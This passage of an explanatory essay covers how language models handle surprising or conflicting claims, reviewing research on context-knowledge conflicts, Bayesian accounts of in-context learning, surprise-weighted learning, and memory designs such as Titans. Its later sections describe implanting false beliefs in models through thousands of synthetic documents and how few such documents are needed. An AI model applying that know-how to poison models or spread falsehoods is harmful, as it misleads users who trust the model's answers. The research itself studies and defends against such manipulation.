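Evidence about the source can reduce both errors. Suppose the chance of foreign troops capturing a president on a given day is one in a million. If it happened, several independent news organisations would almost certainly report it within hours. If it hadn't happened, the chance of them all reporting it might be one in a billion. Given the reports, the capture is therefore about a thousand times more likely to have happened than not. Suppose the hot-dog claim, which is much less extraordinary, began with a probability of one in a thousand.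 A joker could write the blog post about as easily as a champion could, so the post leaves that probability almost unchanged. A well-informed chatbot should therefore accept the capture but not the hot-dog claim, even though the capture was a thousand times less likely to begin with.

This depends on the news organisations being independent. NPR describes networks of pro-Kremlin sites that publish large volumes of articles, some now produced with AI. A hundred copies of one story provide little more evidence than the original, so a chatbot that counts pages without tracing their origins will overestimate how well the story is supported.

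### Measuring the two errors

Researchers can measure both errors by giving a model a document that conflicts with what it learned in training. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) did this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. They asked each question first without a document, then with a relevant passage that contained either the correct answer or one they had altered slightly or absurdly. The table shows what the models of that time did when either the model's first answer or the passage was right, but not both.

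| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

All six models accepted false documents far more often than they rejected true ones. They were less likely to accept a document's answer the further it was from the truth. For example, the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation is 30 milligrams. GPT-4o answered 20 when asked without a document. It changed its answer to 45 when a document gave that figure, but stayed at 20 when a document gave 300.

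A model's initial confidence also had a small effect. For each 10-percentage-point rise in the probability a model had given its own answer, its chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject.

Rejecting implausible claims was always correct in this experiment, because the researchers had made up every extreme answer. In real use, some extreme claims are true, and a model that rejects documents for being implausible would also have rejected Karpathy's articles. An experiment that includes only false documents is even less informative because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

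They also tried a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, after adjusting for documents' tendency to raise confidence, and keeps the more confident answer. In an even mix of the two situations in the table, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. The share of questions on which it wrongly followed the document fell from 30% to 11%, but the share on which it wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2% to 8.5%. If we count only these two errors, the correction helps when the document is the wrong source in more than about a quarter of conflicts, and does more harm than good with a search engine more reliable than that.

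### Later experiments on conflicting information

Newer models still accept many false claims. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, May 2026) tested five models with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came after one confident false sentence, such as the claim that David Nutter had directed an obscure film by Gus Trikonis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 98% of the time.

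The models resisted more if they had already answered the question. When Jeripity Venkata showed them their own earlier answer and then the false sentence, Claude followed the false sentence 85% of the time and GPT-5.5 84%. Well-known facts were also harder to override in this setting. Llama 4 Maverick gave up its answer on 85% of the least popular subjects and 54% of the most popular, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. This may help explain why one Gemini model accepted a single sentence about a film while another rejected a lot of evidence about the date. Almost everything in Gemini 3's training text implied that 2025 had not yet come, and the model had already stated its position when Karpathy argued with it.

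A model can accept a sentence in these tests without treating it as true, because someone who puts a sentence before a question may want an answer based on it. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to rely only on the document, they followed it nearly every time, but this fell to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model, when he told them to use their own knowledge. All of the inserted sentences were false and none named a source, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a model would distinguish a good source from a bad one.

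His account also explains why two earlier teams got different results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored a conflicting passage about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found that they followed one about 96% of the time. The first team had swapped a single name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage still fitted the original answer. The second had used newly written passages that were consistent throughout, though consistency is weak evidence of truth because someone writing a false passage can make it consistent too.

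Other studies also found that models have more trouble resisting plausible falsehoods. In *Task Matters* (2025), models relied more on what they had learned when passages were less plausible, which helped when the task called for that knowledge. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a large earlier study, ConflictBank, in which reasonable-looking conflicts confused models more than explicit factual errors did. Larger models were also more susceptible to conflicts than smaller ones from the same family.

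*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that are disputed or change over time, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. This is a particular problem for breaking news. A new document about who leads a country is more likely to be a genuine update than one about who directed an old film, so a sensible reader would be easier to persuade about the leader. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured how changeable a fact was by the number of edits to its database entry. But his questions were mostly about things that never change, so the edits probably reflected how active the editors were.

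Engineers are unlikely to find one internal setting that controls how much a model relies on the prompt. Researchers identified some *attention heads*, components that carry information between words, that seemed to favour the prompt and others that seemed to favour learned facts. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work in which heads switched roles after a slight change in how much the prompt conflicted with learned facts, so adjusting a single head may not reliably make a model favour either source.

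### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

The calculations about forged articles show what a chatbot ought to conclude, but a network might not follow Bayes' rule at all. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. Training text contains many kinds of document, and to predict the next word well, a network has to work out which kind it is reading. If f stands for a possible explanation of the text so far, such as "film reviews labelled positive or negative", the network would predict new text x with

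p(x | prompt) = ∫ p(x | f) p(f | prompt) df

This is an ordinary Bayesian predictive distribution, although the network never explicitly computes f or its posterior. On this reading, Karpathy's prompt led the model to assign more probability to explanations such as "a story set in the future" than to "real news from 2025". The prior comes from training and the weights don't change during the conversation, so the same model would make the same mistake with the next user unless somebody trained it further.

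Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this idea in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They used the *martingale property*, which applies when the order of the examples doesn't matter, as with coin tosses. It requires a model's prediction to equal the average of the predictions the model would make after seeing one more example drawn from its own forecast.

For instance, suppose a prompt lists seven heads in ten tosses. A Bayesian who began with every bias equally likely gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. After another head the figure would be 9/13, and after a tail 8/13. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is

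(2/3) × (9/13) + (1/3) × (8/13) = 2/3

so imagining the next toss doesn't change the prediction on average. Now suppose a network also starts at 2/3 but moves to 80% after a head and 50% after a tail. Its average is 70%, so it expects to become more confident in heads without receiving any new information. It could talk itself into a conclusion just by generating more text.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments and found violations of the martingale property. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more examples in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They tested models available in 2024, and newer ones may come closer to Bayesian learning.

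The ConflictBank study found that when documents conflicted, larger models favoured whichever evidence came last, although the order of equally good evidence should make no difference. Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which models disregarded what they had learned in over 60% of cases when given an unrelated passage, such as one about medieval poetry before a question about a film. An irrelevant passage has a Bayes factor of 1, so it shouldn't change the answer.

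### The generative predictive p-value

Even an approximate Bayesian account could be useful, because it suggests a way to test whether a model suits a task. In *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?*, Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei (2024) adapt the posterior predictive check to language models. The standard check draws parameter values from the posterior, which a language model doesn't provide, so they have the model continue the dataset in the prompt instead.

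The coin example shows why this works. After seeing the ten tosses, the Bayesian generates an eleventh from their own prediction, updates on it, generates a twelfth, and so on. Over thousands of imagined tosses, the share of heads settles at some value, perhaps 0.6 in one run and 0.75 in the next. Across many runs, these values follow exactly the posterior distribution for the coin's bias, which has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.13. A long enough imagined dataset can therefore stand in for a parameter drawn from the posterior.

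To run the check, the user needs n examples of the task for the prompt and some further real examples to hold back. The steps are as follows:

1. Put the n examples in the prompt.
2. Have the model generate another example and add it to the prompt. Repeat until the prompt holds N examples.
3. From this longer prompt, have the model independently generate n new examples, which form the simulated dataset.
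4. Using the same longer prompt, compute the model's average surprisal per token (a word or part of a word) for the simulated dataset and for the real examples held back.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 M times, and report how often the simulated dataset was at least as surprising as the real one.

The result is the *generative predictive p-value*. A value near 0 means the real examples have higher surprisal under the model than its own examples do, so the model is probably unsuited to the task. A version that needs less compute skips step 2 and measures surprisal using the original prompt.

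Jesson and colleagues prove that the result would equal the posterior predictive p-value if the imagined dataset were infinitely long. The theorem requires the model's predictions to match those of a Bayesian model in which the examples are independent given the explanation f. Different explanations must also give different distributions over examples, because otherwise even infinite data could not identify f. The other conditions are technical, such as the size of the log-likelihood having a finite average. In practice the dataset must stop at some length N, and Jesson and colleagues leave the resulting error to future work.

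Falck and colleagues' results cast doubt on the first condition. If a model's predictions drift as it processes its own output, the imagined datasets aren't draws from any posterior. Jesson and colleagues assume that the model is at least close to one for which the theorem holds, so the case for using the method on real language models rests mainly on experiments.

### Results on language tasks

Their main language experiments used Llama-2 7B, a small model from 2023. It did well at labelling film reviews as positive or negative and sorting news stories by topic, but only slightly better than guessing at judging whether two medical questions meant the same thing and whether one sentence followed from another. For example, when it was shown two versions of a question about whether and how dementia can cause a certain nervous disorder, half of its answers were that the meanings differed, though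 they were the same.

Jesson and colleagues put between 4 and 64 examples in the prompt, generated ten more, and repeated this 20 times. If the p-value fell below a threshold, they predicted that the model could not do the task. They tried thresholds from 1% to 50%, and the full method's predictions were right more than half the time at every one. The full method caught more of the tasks that the model could not do than the version that needs less computation, which raised fewer false alarms but did badly with few examples and a low threshold.

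This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only four tasks, beating a coin toss is a low standard, and ten extra examples are far from infinitely many. With 20 repetitions, the p-value can only be a multiple of 5%, so the 1% and 5% thresholds are the same test because both require a p-value of zero.

In a separate experiment, the full method also indicated whether the prompt held enough examples. When a network had to predict numbers from a curve, its errors tended to be larger when the p-value was lower. The version that needs less computation did not show this pattern. A system could use the full method's p-value to decline to answer until it had more examples.

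The check also worked on images, where a network trained on house numbers had to distinguish them from handwritten digits and from photographs of animals and vehicles. But the photographs were an easier test in this direction, since Glow failed only when it was trained on the photographs and tested on house numbers. The generative predictive p-value flags only inputs that are too surprising, so it could miss unfamiliar inputs that are too easy to predict.

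### Why the check cannot establish that a claim is true

Suppose someone collects 40 reports of Maduro's capture, puts 20 in the prompt and holds back the other 20. Given the first 20, the model will probably predict the rest well, and they will pass the p-value check. Now suppose the capture never happened and a forger wrote the same 40 reports. The model receives the same words, so the p-value has the same distribution. The check measures only how well the model predicts the text, so it can't show whether the reports are true.

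A failed check is also poor evidence that a report is false. Genuine reports could fail because they describe events after the training cutoff, use specialist vocabulary or are written in a language the model knows poorly. Someone would still have to find out why a report failed, and they would learn more about the event by searching for independent reports than from any number of imagined datasets.

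The check can't be run on a single question, such as the one *Wired* asked, because there are no further examples to hold back. The routing software had to decide whether to search based on one sentence about an event that wasn't in the model's training data. Morris's advice, which is simpler than any test of surprise, is that chatbots should consult live, authoritative sources whenever a fact could have changed. They would then search for the name of the current prime minister even when the model assigns a very high probability to one name.

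## Changing a network's weights after a surprise

Training changes a network's weights, and the change lasts, unlike the effect of a prompt on a chatbot. Anyone who trains a network on surprising examples therefore has to decide how much a single example should change the weights.

### A learning rate that depends on surprise

Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, derive the ideal response in a world that is usually stable but can change abruptly. In their example, a friend travels from her office to a coffee shop every day, and her arrival time varies around a steady average. Then a new bridge spares her a detour, and her old arrival times no longer help predict when she will arrive. Liakoni and colleagues assume that the probability of a change is the same before each observation, and that a change replaces the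 old situation with a new one drawn from the starting prior.

The learner compares two predictions of the new observation y:

S = p(y | starting belief) / p(y | current belief)

This ratio is the *Bayes-factor surprise*. It is the Bayes factor for "the world has just changed" against "nothing has changed". If the probability of a change is c, the prior odds of one are m = c / (1 − c), so the posterior odds are mS. Converting odds to a probability gives the learning rate:

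rate = mS / (1 + mS)

The learner then blends two beliefs:

new belief = (1 − rate) × (current belief updated on y) + rate × (starting belief updated on y)

The rate is therefore the probability that the world has just changed and the old data no longer apply. With a 1% chance of change, S = 1 gives a rate of 0.01 and S = 1,000 gives about 0.91. With a 10% chance of change, the same values of S give 0.1 and 0.99.

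Suppose the greenhouse owner starts out sure the thermostat is at 20 degrees, but allows a 1% chance that the gardener moves it to somewhere between 10 and 30 before each reading. A reading of 23 gives a rate of 0.10, 24 gives 0.79, and 26 gives 0.99999. Unlike surprisal, S doesn't depend on how finely the display rounds.

### When the surprise is a fault

The only abrupt event in this model is a lasting change in the world. The model doesn't include sensor faults, so the rule can't identify a strange reading as the result of a broken thermometer.

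If the rule uses only the figures for changed heating and the original model from the earlier table for a reading of 26, it gives a rate of 0.999. But the table also included a faulty thermometer as an explanation, which left changed heating with a probability of only 9%, so the right weight for starting again was 0.09.

A single fault can also trigger two false alarms. With the 1% chance of change, a corrupted reading of 26 makes the owner discard a year of data and centre the estimate on 26. The display's return to 20 then looks like a second change, with a rate of 0.93, and the estimate again depends on one reading.

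A fault and a change both make S large, but the learner should keep its old belief after a fault and start again after a change. Assuming heavy-tailed noise would protect the old belief, but would also make the learner slow to accept a real change.

Richardson (2025), in *Learning with Confidence*, separates how probable an observation seemed from how much the learner trusts it. One of his examples is the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining sensor readings:

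new estimate = old estimate + K × (reading − old estimate), where K = σ² / (σ² + r²)

Here σ² is the variance of the old estimate and r² is the variance of the sensor's errors. If both are 1, K is 0.5, which gives the same compromise as the earlier normal model. K is smaller for a noisier sensor, but it doesn't depend on how surprising a particular reading is.

### What gradient training does

Most training data come without a probability of change or an error variance. Richardson points out that engineers then give every example the same default trust when they choose a learning rate. Duplicating an example in the dataset also increases the trust it gets, usually by accident, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

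The function described earlier that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities is called *softmax*, and language models use it too. If the correct answer has score z and probability p, its training loss is its surprisal, −ln p, and the slope of that loss is

d(−ln p) / dz = p − 1

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so it pushes the correct answer's score up in proportion to 1 − p.

| Probability of the correct answer | Loss in nats | Push on its score |
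|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

An answer the model rated one in a million has 20 times the loss of an answer it rated 50%, but the gradient on its score is only twice as large. Below about one in a hundred, lowering the probability further makes almost no difference to this gradient. The change to the weights can vary more, because it also depends on how strongly each weight affects the scores.

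One step therefore barely changes an extreme probability. If a full step raises an answer's score by 0.1, a probability of one in a million becomes about 1.1 in a million. To reach 50%, the answer's score would have to rise by 13.8 relative to the others. Repeated training on the same answer can raise it that far, whether the repetitions come from independent witnesses or from many copies of one document.

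A network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error has no such limit. The push is proportional to the error, so if the network predicts 20, a reading of 26 has six times the effect of a reading of 21.

### Clipping and filtering

*Gradient clipping* limits the size of a training step. If the gradient's length g exceeds a limit L, the training program multiplies the gradient by L / g, which shortens the step without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to a tenth of its size. Sutradhar and Roger used a limit of 1 to train language models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026).

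Clipping is based on the assumption that an unusually large gradient is more likely to damage the network than to carry information that justifies a large update. It treats a corrupted example and a true report of something unprecedented the same way. It is also usually applied to the average gradient of a batch, so one strange example can reduce the influence of the ordinary examples beside it. In a batch of 64, though, an example whose own gradient has length 20 adds only about 0.3 to the length of the average, so it may not trigger the limit at all.

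Engineers can also remove improbable text before training by scoring each document with a smaller language model and dropping those with the highest average surprisal. This assumes that improbable text is mostly rubbish, which is reasonable for scrambled web pages, but the filter may also remove text in dialects, specialist writing and accounts of new events.

Such a filter is poor at catching false claims in fluent prose. Suppose a 500-token article averages 3 nats per token, and its one false statement depends on a word the model gave a one-in-a-million probability. That word raises the average from 3.00 to about 3.02, so the article passes easily.

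### How one improbable text spreads

Training a model on a text can affect its answers on other subjects. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, using Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts written with another language model's help. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. The 110 texts for each keyword ranged from plain facts through fantasy and falsehood to randomly shuffled words.

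The researchers took one text at a time and put it in 20 to 40 consecutive training batches of eight examples. One text associated the colour vermilion with joy. After training on it, the language model also gave vermilion as a possible colour for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this *priming*, and measure it as

priming = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

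over unrelated sentence openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original text before training on it. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand and rare when it was above. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. It appeared after only three presentations of the text, even with 20 batches between them. It was much weaker when the text was only placed in the prompt, not trained on.

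The first training step can't explain this, because the push on a word's score is already 0.999 of its maximum when the word's probability is one in a thousand. But a less probable word needs more steps at nearly full strength. To reach a probability of 50%, its score must rise by 6.9 if it starts at one in a thousand and by 11.5 if it starts at one in 100,000. If this extra learning caused the priming, learning and priming should increase together. They did in PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, and Sun and colleagues say the mechanism remains unknown.

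Two methods reduced the spread. The *stepping-stone* method rewrites a text so that related words lead up to the surprising one. For the claim that ripe bananas are vermilion, the rewrite mentioned a bright red-orange colour before the word "vermilion". Such rewrites made the keyword less surprising and cut priming by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models.

The other method undoes the largest 8% of the weight changes and keeps the rest. In PaLM 2 this cut priming by a median of 96%, while the model still learned the text and predicted Wikipedia articles as well as before. Results were similar in Gemma and Llama. Sun and colleagues found the method by accident and can't yet explain why it works, but they suggest it may be related to clipping, which also limits large updates.

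Both remedies address how far a claim spreads, not whether it is true, so a model given the stepping-stone treatment still learns that ripe bananas are vermilion. The models were also fairly small, and 20 consecutive presentations is many more than a single web page would normally get.

### Training on documents that assert false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether far more training would implant false claims in a model. For each of 24 claims, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims included invented recent events, subtle technical errors, and obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

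The model firmly adopted most of the plausible claims, using them in related tasks and defending them in arguments with another model. It adopted the obvious falsehoods less firmly. After training on the gravity claim, it used the inverse cube law in physics problems but could identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. The probability the original model gave to a false answer accounted for about 60% of the variation in how firmly the claims were adopted.

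This is compatible with the Outlandish results, in which less probable words spread further, because Sun and colleagues measured whether a word turned up in the wrong places, while Slocum and colleagues measured whether the model's belief in a claim held up under scrutiny. An implausible text can disturb many answers without producing a stable belief.

The plausibility of a claim affected what the model learned much more than the reliability of its source did. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none, and found no strong effect. They then put a warning at the top of every document that its contents were false. This weakened the model's belief only in the obvious falsehoods, although the model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. By Bayes' rule, a document known to be fabricated has a Bayes factor of about 1,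 so it should not change the model's beliefs.

One intervention did stop the model from keeping the claim after training. The training examples were conversations in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

These experiments resemble a coordinated campaign more than a single surprising report. The false claims typically began to take hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A person might also start to believe a claim after reading thousands of apparently separate accounts of it, though probably not if each account carried a warning that it was fake.

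Sutradhar and Roger tested for wider damage in November 2026. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then measured the probability each copy assigned to 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, some newly invented, being real. The copies had become worse at telling the two groups apart, although their scores on three standard tests of ability had hardly changed.

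Another copy learned from documents about many false facts, each preceded by a label stating the relevant fact. It kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, possibly because the label made each document less surprising, so training needed to change less elsewhere in the network. The label also let the model tie the false claims to a particular context. Obvious falsehoods were still among the hardest to implant, especially when users challenged the model's answers.

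### Titans: a memory that stores surprises

Google's Titans design changes some of its weights while the model is in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention, which handles recent text, with a small network that serves as long-term memory. From each token, the system computes two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and the memory M should return the value when given the key. Its loss is the squared error:

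loss = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The gradient of this loss is the "surprise" signal. After each token, the memory's weights change as follows:

step = η × previous step − θ × gradient

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + step

During its original training, the system learns how to set the three numbers η, θ and α for each token. θ controls how strongly the new surprise changes the memory, η controls how much of the last step carries over, and α controls how much the memory forgets. The carry-over lets the memory keep what follows a surprising event, even if those tokens are unsurprising.

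To see the risk, suppose a memory holds a single number, initially 20, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0. A false reading of 26 gives a gradient of −12 and moves the memory to 21.2. The next reading is a correct 20, which lowers the memory by 0.24, but half of the previous step carries over and raises it by 0.6. The memory ends at 21.56, further from 20 than it was after the false reading. Trained settings could avoid this, but only if the system had learned to recognise such faults.

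In the Titans paper's own tests, a 760-million-parameter version that feeds its memory into attention averaged 52.5% on eight language and commonsense tests, against 48.6% for a standard Transformer, the usual design for language models. The researchers also hid a piece of information in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it. In one version of this test, with about 16,000 tokens, Titans succeeded 95% of the time and three rival designs never did. Removing the carry-over or the forgetting made the memory worse.

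An independent test was less favourable. Google had not released its code, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, built a small version from the paper. The memory improved results compared with attention alone, but the full system did not always beat established models, one of which was better at recommending films. They then froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse. Their version was much smaller than Google's, so the larger system may not fail in the same way.

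The surprise signal does not distinguish errors from new information. It measures the mismatch between a stored value and a new one, which can be the same for a true report and a forged one. In principle, the model could learn to reduce θ for text that looks unreliable, but a memory scores well on the hidden-information test by keeping an out-of-place sentence whether or not it is true. *ATLAS* (2025), a later design, measures surprise over a stretch of text instead of one token at a time. This could make the memory less sensitive to a single corrupted token, but a consistent false story would still enter the memory.

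*ATLAS* also notes that what such a memory learns typically doesn't carry over to a new context after someone clears the memory. Clearing it would remove both forged and true reports. To keep only the true ones, someone would have to check each report against an independent source before adding it to the permanent weights.
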